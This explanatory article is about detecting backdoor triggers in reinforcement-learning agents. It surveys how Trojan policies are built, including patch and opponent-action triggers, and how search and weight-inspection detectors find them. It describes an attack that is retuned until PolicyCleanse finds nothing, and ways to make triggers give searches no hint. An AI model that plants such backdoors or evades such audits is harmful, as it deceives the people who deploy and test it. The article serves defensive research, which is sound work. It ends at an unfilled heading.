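# Detecting hidden backdoor triggers in reinforcement-learning policies: testing methods and their statistical limits

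## What a backdoored policy is and what a tester can observe

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it when things go well. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action, or gives a probability to each action, in every state the agent can meet. The rule is usually a neural network. A backdoored policy, also called a Trojan policy, behaves normally until a particular condition, the trigger, appears, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. The risk arises wherever one party trains a policy and another deploys it, which is common because training is expensive. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of a malicious insider who alters the rewards of a driving agent so that it disregards stop signs whenever a certain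 sticker is close by. On roads without the sticker, the car would drive normally and its buyer would notice nothing wrong.

### States, actions and return

Picture a delivery robot in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of squares. At every step the robot is in some state, which here means its square, the way it faces and any floor markings in view. It has three actions: turn left, turn right, go forward. After each action the environment supplies a new state and a reward, 1 for reaching the loading bay and 0 otherwise. The policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s, so the robot may well do different things on two visits to the same square. The return of an episode is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

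r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a short route is worth more than a long one. A rollout is one run of the policy in the warehouse or in a simulator of it.

Suppose someone has trained the robot to turn away from the bay only when there is a blue triangle on the floor nearby. In a warehouse without blue triangles, its return matches that of a robot without the backdoor. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) describes a similar agent in a small grid world called LavaWorld. The agent has to cross a river of lava through a gap and reach a green square, and an extra line of three lava squares lies somewhere on the map. When that line forms a cross or a T with the river, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and went to the pattern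 in 94 of 100 episodes with it. Vyas and colleagues later trained a clean agent and a backdoored one in the same world. Both succeeded about 95% of the time over 1,000 trigger-free episodes, so an ordinary evaluation would have scored them about the same.

### Two policies joined by a condition

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, write a backdoored policy as a pair:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if triggered, and π_win(s) otherwise.

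Here π_win plays to win and π_fail plays to lose as fast as it can. If an attacker shipped this rule as program code, anyone reading the code would notice the branch. A single network was therefore trained to imitate the pair, so the rule exists only as a pattern in the weights, and a tester who inspects the network won't find an explicit check for blue triangles.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) define the attacker's aims in terms of expected return. The backdoored policy's return should be within a small margin of a normally trained policy's when the trigger is absent, and as low as possible when it is present. They also require that a normally trained policy earn about the same return with or without the trigger, a condition that matters more to the tester than to the attacker. It distinguishes a backdoor from ordinary fragility, since neural networks fail on many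 odd inputs even when nobody has tampered with them. Checking this condition requires a clean policy for comparison, which a tester who bought the policy from someone else rarely has.

### Patches, opponents and rare conditions

The simplest triggers are patches added to the agent's sensor input. Kiourti and colleagues used a 3×3 block of pixels in the upper left corner of the screen in six Atari video games. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle, they inserted the patch at every step from a random moment on and counted the steps until the agent lost a life. Their three backdoored agents lasted between 20 and 26 steps on average, roughly the time between two strokes of the paddle, compared with 723 for a normally trained agent. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 steps and the normally trained agent 613. These differences are small relative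 to the variation from one game of Breakout to the next (the standard deviations range from 364 to 549).

Patch attacks have since become more reliable. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) tested one in six environments, including simulated driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. In all six, the agents took the attacker's chosen action 100% of the time when the trigger was in the observation. Their average return during training was at least 96.5% of a clean agent's in every environment. Where that average was lowest, the standard deviation was 25.4 points, so a tester could not identify a backdoored agent from the shortfall alone.

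In a contest between two agents, an attacker who cannot alter the victim's observations directly can still influence them through the opponent's actions. Wang and colleagues showed this in four simulated contests between jointed figures with human-like or ant-like bodies. Their trigger was simply the opponent standing still for a while. The table gives the victim's share of wins.

| Contest | After the trigger | Without the trigger | Clean agent |
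|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 9.9% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humans) | 17.0% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Sumo (humans) | 10.9% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

In three of the contests, the dormant backdoor barely changes the win rate. The backdoored sumo wrestler draws more often than a clean one, and its win rate is about seven percentage points lower, even when nobody triggers it. A tester who had a clean wrestler for comparison could have become suspicious. The victims are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. They need that memory because the opponent may have resumed normal play well before the victim falls over. *BAFFLE* (2022) surveys earlier attacks and lists other triggers that unfold over time, including one vehicle accelerating or braking in a traffic-control system and a pattern spread over a series of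 observations.

A patch looks out of place, but some triggers resemble normal input. Ashcraft and Karra call a trigger in-distribution if the environment can itself produce the pattern, and simple if the unmodified environment never could. The lava cross is in-distribution because it is a valid map. For Vyas and colleagues, an in-distribution trigger must fit the expected range of data, depend on conditions that are extremely rare naturally, and be something the attacker can bring about on purpose. Their own Breakout trigger, a single missing tile in the wall, is hard to classify under the two definitions because it resembles an ordinary game screen, but the game's mechanics do not in practice produce it. The difference matters to a tester because someone who runs enough LavaWorld maps may meet the cross by chance, while someone who plays unmodified Breakout will not see the missing tile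 however long they play. The blue triangle could be either kind, depending on whether the warehouse paints triangles on its floor for other reasons.

These kinds of trigger overlap. For example, an opponent's legal moves are often in-distribution too. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) covers both patches and action sequences with one definition by treating a patch as a trigger of length one.

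### Why tests for image classifiers do not carry over

Backdoor research started with image classifiers, which give each picture one label that is either right or wrong. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector for classifiers, uses this by looking for a small patch that pushes many different pictures to the same label. Kiourti and colleagues tried it on their Breakout agents. It recovered something close to the real patch when the trigger forced one fixed action, but it failed when the trigger made the agent act at random, because the method assumes that a trigger leads to a single output. Clean policies are also random, and in many states no single action is the correct one. If the robot can go round a shelf either way, seeing it go left doesn't show whether it has a backdoor.

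A backdoor is harder to detect when its trigger spans several steps or its damage comes late. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *PolicyCleanse* that the tester does not know the length of the trigger sequence and may face continuous actions, which cannot be listed exhaustively. Even with only five possible actions, there are 5¹⁰ ten-step sequences, or nearly ten million. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) stress in *BadRL* that a wrong action can lead the agent into a state from which little further reward is possible, so harm has to be judged by cumulative reward and not by the step at which the trigger appeared. When Guo and colleagues ran the failing half of a backdoored policy beside a benign policy, they learned little from the first steps and found it safer to compare cumulative rewards after about 40 steps.

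A deviation may also leave the return unchanged. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, describe an environment in which a corridor leads at random to one of M side rooms. They consider M policies that act alike, except that each takes a different action in one room of its own. Neither the reward nor the next state depends on that action, so all M policies earn the maximum return. A tester who searches for inputs that lower the return learns nothing about which policy is running. They built the example to isolate a mathematical difficulty, and it is no evidence that trained agents commonly look like this. In a warehouse, a similar case might involve two equally long routes round a shelf, with the blue triangle sending the robot along the one that passes an open door. If the reward has no term for the door, the return is the same. Chen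 and colleagues count a sequence as a valid trigger when it leads to low return, so they would not count the triangle, although the owner of the warehouse might.

### What the tester can see

How much a tester can learn depends on what they can choose and what they can observe in return. The levels of access below are listed from weakest to strongest. Shihab and colleagues draw the distinction between sample and exact queries.

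| Access | What the tester chooses | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Passive testing | Nothing; situations arrive as they come | What the robot did in them |
| Sample query | A state, such as "beside the triangle, facing north" | One action drawn from the policy, such as "left" |
| Exact query | A state | All the probabilities, such as "left 0.6, right 0.4" |
| Open weights | Any input and any computation on the network | The probabilities, plus everything inside the network |

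Each level of access includes the one above it. A tester who knows the exact probabilities can draw any number of samples from them, so a task that can't be done with exact queries can't be done with sample queries either. A tester with the weights can compute the probabilities for any input.

Some published defences do not fit neatly into one row. Guo and colleagues let the tester run the agent in its environment and record observations, transitions and rewards, but give no access to the training procedure. Chen and colleagues assume a black-box agent and a simulator. In both cases the tester can steer towards particular situations and observe sampled actions there. Vyas and colleagues give the tester the architecture, the weights and an unmodified copy of the environment, but assume the user lacks the computing power to retrain anything.

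Putting a policy in a chosen state can also take work. With a real robot and no simulator, the tester may have to paint the triangle. A recurrent network's response depends on earlier observations as well as the current one, so the tester has to replay the preceding steps as part of the query. Chen and colleagues handle this in theory by including in the state whether the trigger has fired.

### Deciding, finding and noticing

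People use "detection" for at least three tasks. One is deciding whether a policy is backdoored. In principle, a tester could do this from peculiarities in the weights, without learning what the trigger is.

A tester can also look for a functional trigger, meaning any input that sets off the hidden behaviour often enough, whether or not it is the one the attacker planted. Guo and colleagues call this a pseudo trigger. A functional trigger is strong evidence because other people can replay it and watch the agent fail, and the owner can train the agent against it. It does not by itself show that anyone planted a backdoor, for the same reason that Kiourti and colleagues added their condition about normally trained policies. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the tester looked in the wrong places.

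The remaining task is to detect a trigger as it fires in deployment, rather than to judge the policy beforehand. A monitor must recognise quickly that something is wrong so that the system can switch to a safe fallback, such as handing a car over to a human driver. Kiourti and colleagues list repairing the policy separately, as mitigation.

### False alarms, misses and the evidence in one sample

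Each of these tests has a false-alarm rate α, the chance of flagging a clean policy, and a miss rate η, the chance of passing a backdoored one. For a monitor, both rates are measured over episodes instead of policies. Vyas and colleagues report that simple classifiers caught up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger while flagging 3% of those without, so at best η was 8% with α at 3%.

How low the two rates can go depends on how different the two cases look to the tester. Let p0 be the distribution of a sample when the suspected trigger is inert, and p1 its distribution when the trigger is real. Say that beside the triangle a clean robot turns left half the time, like a fair coin, and a backdoored robot turns left with probability 0.6, like a bent one. (Shihab and colleagues use a coin of this sort as one of their benchmarks.) The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in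 probability that p0 and p1 give to any one event. For a single turn the event "left" has probability 0.5 under one and 0.6 under the other, so TV is 0.1. Every test obeys

α + η ≥ 1 − TV,

and a tester who sees one turn therefore cannot bring the sum of the two error rates below 0.9. The rule "flag the robot if it turns left" has α = 0.5 and η = 0.4, which is exactly that. Blind guessing gives a sum of 1.

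More turns help. If the tester watches 100 turns and flags the robot at 55 or more lefts, α is about 18% and η about 13%. Raising the cutoff to 60 lowers α to about 3% but raises η to about 46%. Changing the cutoff trades one error for the other, so to lower both, the tester needs more samples or a trigger with a stronger effect.

TV is awkward for counting samples because it cannot exceed 1 and so does not simply add up from one sample to the next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, does add up when the samples are independent. It is the average, over samples from p0, of the logarithm of how much more probable p0 makes the sample than p1 does. Write D for its value on one sample:

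D = KL(p0‖p1) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

For the robot, each left turn adds 0.18 to the evidence for a real trigger and each right turn subtracts 0.22. If the robot is clean, it turns left and right equally often, so the evidence against a trigger grows by an average of 0.02 per turn, or about 2 over a hundred turns. Swapping p0 and p1 generally changes the divergence, although KL(p1‖p0) is nearly the same in this example.

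D varies widely from trigger to trigger. The agents that Kiourti and colleagues trained towards one target action took it 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. If a clean agent would take that action a quarter of the time and the backdoored one takes it 99% of the time, D is about 2.9, more than 140 times the figure for the bent coin. If a trigger always forces "left", D is infinite, because a single right turn beside the triangle rules that trigger out. A few samples in the right state would be enough to test for backdoors as strong as the published ones, and nearly all the work is in getting the agent into that state.

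## Searching for inputs that make the agent fail

A tester with a simulator does not have to wait for a trigger to turn up. They can try inputs on purpose and see which ones make the agent do badly. There are far too many inputs to try them all, so the published methods treat the search as an optimisation problem in which the tester earns whatever the suspect agent loses. If Rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, the tester looks for the opponent's actions a₁, …, a_T that maximise

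E[−R₁ − γR₂ − … − γ^(T−1)R_T].

Chen and colleagues state the problem this way. When the trigger is a patch, the tester chooses where to alter the screen instead of how the opponent moves. The search is for a functional trigger, so any input that lowers the agent's return enough counts.

### A second agent that hunts for the trigger

PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues' method for two-agent contests, solves this problem with reinforcement learning. The tester trains a second agent, the probing policy, to play against the suspect, whose weights are frozen. Each episode has two phases. In the performing phase, the probing policy plays for 40 steps against an ant or 10 against a humanoid, and its reward at each step is the negative of the suspect's. In the observing phase, it stands still for 50 steps while the tester watches the suspect. If a humanoid falls over, or an ant's total reward is abnormally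 low, the probing policy receives a large bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty of the same size.

The observing phase gives a slow failure time to appear. In a test on humanoid agents, detection accuracy rose as this phase grew longer and levelled off at about 50 steps. Keeping the opponent still also makes a failure easier to interpret, because a skilful opponent can beat an agent that has no backdoor, whereas falling over in front of a motionless one is suspicious.

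The bonus is all or nothing, so it gives the probing policy no guidance before the first success. If only the exact planted sequence worked, the policy would almost never succeed. Guo, Li and Liu (2022), in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, therefore tested sequences near the trigger. They added random perturbations of increasing size to the real trigger actions and counted the agent's failures over 1,000 runs in each game. The agent failed most often after the exact trigger, and its failure rate declined gradually as the perturbations grew. Because of this trigger smoothness, which they call smooth degradation, the search only has to find a sequence close to the trigger.

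The later version omits this argument and relies instead on the drop in reward a few steps after activation. In that version, the probing policy still finds movements that differ from the planted ones but have a similar effect. The smoothness result comes only from backdoors built with the method of Wang and colleagues, and other methods might produce sharper triggers.

### How many seeds a tester needs

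A single run of the search can miss a backdoor because of where the two agents start, which the environment's random seed determines. Guo and colleagues estimate that the backdoor activates from about 70% of starting states. They therefore train each probing policy on one fixed seed, repeat the search on other seeds, and flag the agent if at least one run finds a trigger.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four games, using 500 environment seeds. Within 2,000 training iterations, the search found a trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. Because these percentages count seeds rather than agents, the method can still detect a backdoored agent when most seeds fail. They report that it classified every agent correctly when they ran several seeds in parallel for up to 2,500 iterations.

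The low figures also reflect two weaker kinds of backdoor, in which the triggered agent moves at random or stands still instead of failing as fast as it can. With these backdoors, triggered ants failed at most 39.4% of the time and triggered humanoids at most 75.9%, and the search found the triggers on fewer seeds. In the 2022 version, which used only fast-failing agents, the lowest rate was 46.7%.

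Suppose each seed gives an independent chance p of a find. The chance of at least one find in k seeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a tester who wants a 95% chance needs

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.116, the right-hand side is 24.3, so the tester needs 25 seeds. For p = 0.366, it is 6.6, so seven seeds are enough. In a separate experiment by Guo and colleagues, one seed exposed about 80% of the backdoored agents in three of the four games, and three seeds exposed all of them. The same result appears in the 2022 version, so it presumably concerns fast-failing agents. At p = 0.116, three seeds would succeed only 31% of the time.

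Drawing seeds at random makes the runs against one agent independent, but the formula also assumes that p is the same for every agent, which may not be true. If half of all backdoored agents had p = 0.232 and the other half had p = 0, the average would still be 11.6%, but 25 seeds would expose almost all of the first half and none of the second. In the agents that Guo and colleagues tested, p was evidently above zero, since the search eventually exposed all of them. A tester with a policy from an unknown attacker can't assume the same.

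Extra seeds also raise the false-alarm rate α, because one find is enough to flag the agent. If a clean agent produced a spurious find on one seed in 1,000, a tester would flag it 2.5% of the time with 25 seeds and 39% of the time with 500. Guo and colleagues found no trigger in any clean agent, but with only 50 clean agents per game, the true α in a given game could still be as high as about 6%. Their 2022 version used a stricter rule, flagging an agent only if the share of successful seeds passed a threshold such as 10%. With 25 seeds, that rule requires at least three finds and would miss an agent with p = 0.116 in 43% of tests.

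A failure found by the search might also come from an ordinary weakness that nobody planted, which Guo and colleagues call a natural Trojan. They argue against this explanation because the same search found nothing in clean agents, and because most of the movements it recovered are close to the real trigger and far from normal play. The second reason is weaker for the ants, whose real trigger lies on the border between normal movements and the recovered ones.

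### Planning instead of training

Plan2Cleanse, the method of Chen and colleagues, plans the opponent's moves with Monte Carlo tree search instead of using a probing policy. The root of the tree is a starting state, and each branch is an action the opponent could take. In each round, the search follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new action there, and continues the game in the simulator to measure how much reward the suspect agent loses. It then updates the branches it followed with the result, so later rounds spend more time on opening moves that have led to failures.

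The opponent can set each of its joints to any value, so the search can't try every action and needs a rule for choosing which ones to add. Plan2Cleanse divides the action space into Voronoi cells, one for each action tried so far. Each cell contains the points closer to its own action than to any other tried action. With probability ω, the search draws the next action from the whole space; otherwise, it draws from the cell of the best action so far.

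For example, suppose the action is a single number between 0 and 1, and the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with 0.5 doing the most damage. The cell of 0.5 runs from 0.35 to 0.7. If the next draw from that cell is 0.6 and does even more damage, the best cell becomes the smaller interval from 0.55 to 0.75. The samples gather around harmful actions, and occasional draws from the whole space help keep the search from settling on the wrong region. The choice of ω made little difference in the experiments.

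The value of an action depends on what can follow it. Plan2Cleanse uses a max-backup rule,

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the suspect loses at this step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the follow-up actions a′ that the search has tried there. Many tree searches average over the follow-ups instead, which would be a poor choice for triggers. If 19 of 20 continuations do nothing and one costs the suspect 100 points, the average is 5 and the maximum is 100. With the maximum, a single success is enough to draw the search back to that branch.

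However, in a noisy game, the highest-scoring sequence may be a harmless one after which the agent failed by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore replay each candidate and accept it only if it reliably causes the failure.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The acceptance test depends on the environment. A humanoid has failed if it falls. In the ant game, where failure is less clear-cut, Chen and colleagues compare the candidate with 500 random action sequences. Let x be the reward the suspect loses under the candidate, and m the median loss under the random sequences. The median absolute deviation, MAD, is the median distance of those 500 losses from m. The anomaly index is

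(x − m) / (1.4826 × MAD),

and a candidate passes if its index exceeds 4. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the losses follow a normal distribution. If the median loss were 10 and the MAD 5, the denominator would be 7.4 and a candidate that cost the suspect 50 points would have an index of 5.4. Guo and colleagues also set their cutoff for ants at an index of 4.

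Medians are useful here because some of the random sequences may activate the backdoor. A few huge losses would inflate the standard deviation and could hide a real trigger, but they barely change the median.

The replay matters because a search tries many sequences, and a harmless one can pass the cutoff of 4 by chance. If losses are normally distributed, a harmless sequence passes about once in 32,000 tries. A search of 1,000 sequences then has about a 3% chance of at least one false find, and a tester who runs 500 such searches, each with a different seed, should expect about 16 of them to produce one. Real losses may not be normal, so these figures are only a guide.

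### What the two methods found

Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies for each of three environments. Two were the ant and humanoid versions of Run to Goal in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The third was a simulated O-RAN network, a type of mobile network with open interfaces, in which the policy assigns phones to base stations and sets their power. The attacker controls one phone in this network, and the trigger is a series of crafted signal measurements from that phone. The network policies were divided into three grades by how readily the trigger activates the backdoor. Each search method used 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the average share of seeds that led to a successful search and, in brackets, the number of seeds needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, calculated with the formula above.

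| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% (4) | 59.5% (4) | 94.6% (2) |
| Humanoid | 3.0% (99) | 60.9% (4) | 99.7% (1) |
| O-RAN, high response | 1.3% (229) | 94.9% (2) | 93.6% (2) |
| O-RAN, moderate response | 2.0% (149) | 48.4% (5) | 90.6% (2) |
| O-RAN, minimal response | 1.5% (199) | 12.1% (24) | 73.5% (3) |

Training a probing policy gained almost nothing over random movement on the ants. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant has a limited range of motion, so random play sometimes hits the trigger. This explanation fits the size of the actions, which consist of 8 numbers for an ant and 17 for a humanoid. If a trigger needed every number to be in the correct half of its range for one step, a random ant would do this once in 256 tries and a random humanoid once in about 131,000. Guo and colleagues had not tried random search on backdoored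 agents, so their ant results alone could not show how much the training contributed.

Plan2Cleanse clearly leads in four of the five rows and ties with PolicyCleanse in the other. Part of the lead reflects the budget of 1,000 episodes, since PolicyCleanse reached about 80% on humanoids in its own paper with 3,000. The results also vary widely. PolicyCleanse's 12.1% average has a standard deviation of 13.3 percentage points, so some of the results behind it were probably close to zero, and 24 seeds would not be enough in those cases.

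Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulator steps per humanoid trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. They searched ten-step sequences, so 46 steps is fewer than five sequences. That seems too few to find a first trigger, since random search usually fails to find one in 1,000 episodes. The average may include many triggers that lie close together, because the neighbours of a known trigger take few steps to find.

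There were two checks for false positives. In the first, the backdoored policies played without a trigger, with no recorded failures, which shows that they do not collapse on their own. In the second, more demanding check, the whole search was run on clean policies and found no valid triggers. The recovered sequences also resembled the planted ones. For humanoids, their average distance from the true trigger was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for sequences from a clean model, which makes it less likely that the search had merely found an unrelated weakness.

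For the Atari games Pong and Breakout, the method locates a patch that is already on the screen. It divides each frame into 49 cells, paints over one cell at a time, and checks whether the policy's action changes. If only one cell changes the action, the frame counts as a vote for that cell. In the test, about a tenth of 1,000 frames contained the patch, and between 70% and 94% of the votes were for the correct location, depending on the pattern. The method cannot find a patch that appears in none of the tester's frames. Vote counts for backdoored and clean policies can also be close. A square patch received 14 votes with a backdoored policy, while a single cell received 9 with a clean policy that was shown a patch. Chen and colleagues treat the second result as clean because those 9 votes were only half of the 18 counted.

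A tester who has found a trigger can use it to repair the agent. Guo and colleagues replace the agent's bad actions in the failing episodes with better ones and retrain it on a mixture of these and normal episodes. Chen and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and watch the opponent during play. When the opponent's action falls in a region known to be dangerous, a planner simulates several alternatives and overrides the policy with the best one. Planning raised the humanoid's share of wins under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for the retrained agent. On the ants, retraining did better, with 40.3% against 31.3% for planning.

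### Without a simulator

Both methods assume that the tester can run the suspect policy thousands of times in an environment they control. Chen and colleagues reply that developers of robots and self-driving cars already test in simulators before release, and that detailed digital copies of real systems are becoming more common. This is reasonable for developers of self-driving cars, but less so for a small firm that buys a warehouse robot. On the real robot, 1,000 one-minute episodes would take almost 17 hours for a single seed, not counting the time to return the robot to its starting position before each episode.

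An inaccurate simulator causes two kinds of error, and only one is easy to correct. The tester can replay a failure on the real warehouse floor and discard it if it happens only in the simulator. But if the simulator cannot draw a blue triangle, the search will never try one, and its output will not show the omission. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, Plan2Cleanse's detection rates hardly changed. It also produced no false positives in 100,000 episodes. That experiment tested errors in measuring success, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform in a simulator with the wrong objects or physics.

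### Harm that does not show in the return

The search looks for drops in reward, so it works less well when the trigger does less damage. PolicyCleanse had a harder time exposing agents that stood still or moved at random when triggered than those that failed quickly. Similarly, in the mobile network, Plan2Cleanse and PolicyCleanse both did worse on phones close to the base station, where a strong normal signal masked the trigger's effect. For phones far from the station, Plan2Cleanse found triggers on 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40%.

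An attacker can exploit this by making the triggered agent fail more slowly, and Guo and colleagues built such an attack against their own method. They trained a backdoored agent, ran PolicyCleanse on it, adjusted how badly the agent should fail, and repeated the cycle until the search no longer found anything. This took 10 to 13 rounds and succeeded in all four games, with one agent per game. However, it reduced the attack's effectiveness by more than 19.6%, and in three of the games the triggered agent failed hardly more often than an agent that had seen no trigger. Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker has little reason to use this approach. That holds for an attacker who wants to win wrestling matches, but one with a different aim might be content with slow or occasional damage.

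Some backdoors may not reduce return at all, which leaves this search with no signal to guide it. *TrojanWorld* (2026), which studies backdoors in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, describes a milder version of the problem. An agent may occasionally take the kind of action the attacker wants with little change in overall performance, so the paper also measures how often the agent's action comes close to the attacker's target when no trigger is present. A tester generally can't compute this measure because, unlike the attacker, they don't know the target.

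Chen and colleagues answer that reward is only their default signal. Before searching, a tester can add a penalty to the reward for any outcome they consider undesirable, such as a fall, a lost connection or a breach of a safety rule. Their humanoid experiments already do this to some extent, since they count a fall as a find. They also replaced the usual rewards with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and detection remained close to 100%. The signal can therefore be crude, but the tester still has to know what to look for. The warehouse owner could penalise the robot for passing an open door, but only if they realised that the door mattered.

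### Triggers that give no hint

A guided search also needs partly correct triggers to affect the agent measurably. Suppose a trigger consists of ten moves with five options for each. If every correct move made the agent slightly worse, a tester could find the moves one at a time in at most 50 trials. If only the complete sequence had any effect, all other sequences would score the same, and 1,000 trials would have about one chance in 10,000 of including the right one. Tree search would then do no better than guessing, because no branch would look more promising than another.

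In the published backdoors, the reward does seem to help guide a search toward the trigger. Otherwise, Plan2Cleanse could hardly have found triggers on 73.5% of seeds in the hardest network setting, where random search managed 1.5%. Chen and colleagues use this result in their reply on rare triggers. They accept that tree search cannot cover every sequence and may miss low-probability triggers, a limitation they consider common to search methods. They argue that following the reward makes such triggers much more likely to be found within a fixed budget, and that testers can repeat the search with other seeds. This reply is convincing only for triggers that the reward helps locate, because without that guidance each new seed just adds more guesses.

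*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), an early study of backdoored agents with memory in a grid world full of holes, found that some unintended patterns also activated the backdoor and lowered the agent's performance in normal use. These near-misses help a tester search for the trigger, and they can also reveal the backdoor in an ordinary evaluation, so attackers have a reason to avoid them. The study suggests that an attacker could do this by lowering the trigger's recall, the share of genuine triggers the agent responds to. The backdoor would then activate by accident less often, but it would also sometimes fail to work when the attacker wanted it.

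## Inspecting a policy whose weights are available

A tester who only watches rollouts learns nothing from a partly correct trigger unless it visibly changes what the agent does, but a tester with the weights can measure much smaller effects. Suppose a faint blue smudge on the floor doubles the warehouse robot's probability of turning away from the bay, from 0.001 to 0.002. This would be hard to notice in a thousand rollouts, but the tester can read both probabilities exactly from the network's output. The tester can also compute the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with each number in the input. For a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, one backward pass through the network gives all 7,056 rates. The tester shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability, computes a new gradient and repeats. This technique is called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion.

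The procedure nearly always finds a candidate trigger, because small, carefully chosen changes can cause errors in clean networks too. The tester then has to judge whether the change is abnormally small or abnormally effective.

### Neural Cleanse without a target label

For each label, Neural Cleanse (2019) finds the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign that label to many pictures. In a clean classifier, this patch tends to be large because it has to override what the picture shows. A planted trigger provides a shortcut, so the method identifies the attacker's label by its patch being much smaller than the others.

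To use this idea on a policy, the tester replaces labels with actions. For each action a, they look for a change δ to the observation that maximises

average over states s of log π(a | s + δ) − λ‖δ‖₁.

Here ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs, and λ sets how heavily size counts against a candidate.

Comparing patch sizes works poorly when there are few actions. The warehouse robot has three, so the tester has only three patches to compare. If they cover 30, 40 and 41 pixels, the median is 40 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the smallest patch has an anomaly index of 6.7, well above the cutoff of 4 that the search methods use for ants. But a clean robot could easily produce these numbers, because it already goes forward in most states and a small patch is enough to make it go forward in the rest.

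The method also has no target action to search for when the trigger makes the agent act at random, as Kiourti and colleagues found. It cannot test continuous actions one by one, and there is no patch to find when the trigger is an opponent's behaviour.

### BIRD: looking for inflated expectations

Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD* (2023), avoid the need for a target action by using a side effect of how attackers train backdoors. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of Plan2Cleanse.) Many agents learn a value network Q alongside the policy, which predicts the return that will follow an action in a given state. An attacker who rewards the agent for obeying the trigger also teaches Q to predict high returns when the trigger is present. The tester therefore looks for the change δ that maximises

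average over states s of Σₐ π(a | s + δ) Q(s + δ, a),

with the states weighted by how often the policy visits them. Two penalties narrow the search. One favours changes that affect few pixels, and the other favours smooth patches over scattered dots.

BIRD draws candidate patches from a probability distribution, scores them with Q, and shifts the distribution towards those that score well. It does this instead of following the gradient of Q to reduce the risk of finding an input that confuses Q without changing the agent's behaviour. The distribution can also depend on the state, which in principle allows for triggers that move around the screen.

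The tester then adds δ to every observation and runs the agent in the real environment. If Q is honest, the change should lead to better actions or make little difference. If an attacker has inflated Q, the actual return should collapse. BIRD measures this with

φ = (return with δ − return without δ) / largest possible difference in return,

and flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower.

The planted triggers show how strict this cutoff is. In Breakout, the trigger cut the backdoored agents' average score from 298 to 8, so φ is −0.97 if the denominator is 298. In the submarine game Seaquest, the score fell from 1,719 to 146. The same calculation gives −0.92, which barely meets the cutoff. A trigger that halved the score would give −0.5, and BIRD would classify the policy as clean. Chen, Guo and colleagues chose the cutoff to avoid false alarms when a tester has no clean policies for comparison.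 The cutoff also relies on the assumption that every policy under test is well trained.

### How well BIRD detects

The main experiment covered nine attack scenarios with ten policies in each, five backdoored and five clean. Chen, Guo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of backdoored policies caught, FP the number of clean policies flagged, and FN the number of backdoored policies missed. Neural Cleanse and a newer classifier tool called Pixel did poorly in all six scenarios where they could be applied. In three scenarios, Chen, Guo and colleagues also kept BIRD's reconstructed triggers but judged them by size instead of by lost reward.

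| Scenario | F1, judged by lost reward | F1, judged by trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert (Atari game, patch) | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| COMA (team combat game, patch) | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You Shall Not Pass (opponent's actions) | 0.667 | 0.263 |

With five backdoored policies out of ten, a score of 0.909 means BIRD caught all five and flagged one clean policy. The score of 0.667 is much less impressive, because flagging all ten policies without inspecting them would give the same result. It also implies at least one false alarm, since that score is impossible without one.

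The size column is hard to interpret. Chen, Guo and colleagues say these scores are the best they could get by tuning the threshold, but a threshold loose enough to flag everything would have scored 0.667 in all three rows. The advantage of judging by reward is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

The weak result on You Shall Not Pass may come from how the backdoor is made. Wang and colleagues' imitation method doesn't require a poisoned reward, so Q may contain no inflated values for BIRD to find.

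Even a perfect score on ten policies leaves the error rates uncertain. If a detector raises no false alarms on five clean policies, the false-alarm rate α could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Another test, in Space Invaders, varied the trigger's shape, size and frequency in training. F1 stayed between 0.833 and 1, but each variation again involved only ten policies.

BIRD also needs the value network, which an agent does not use when it acts. A seller could leave it out or supply a benign one, as Chen, Guo and colleagues discuss. The tester could train a new value network from ordinary rollouts, but if those rollouts never contain the trigger, the network will have no inflated values around it.

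### A restored trigger is not the planted one

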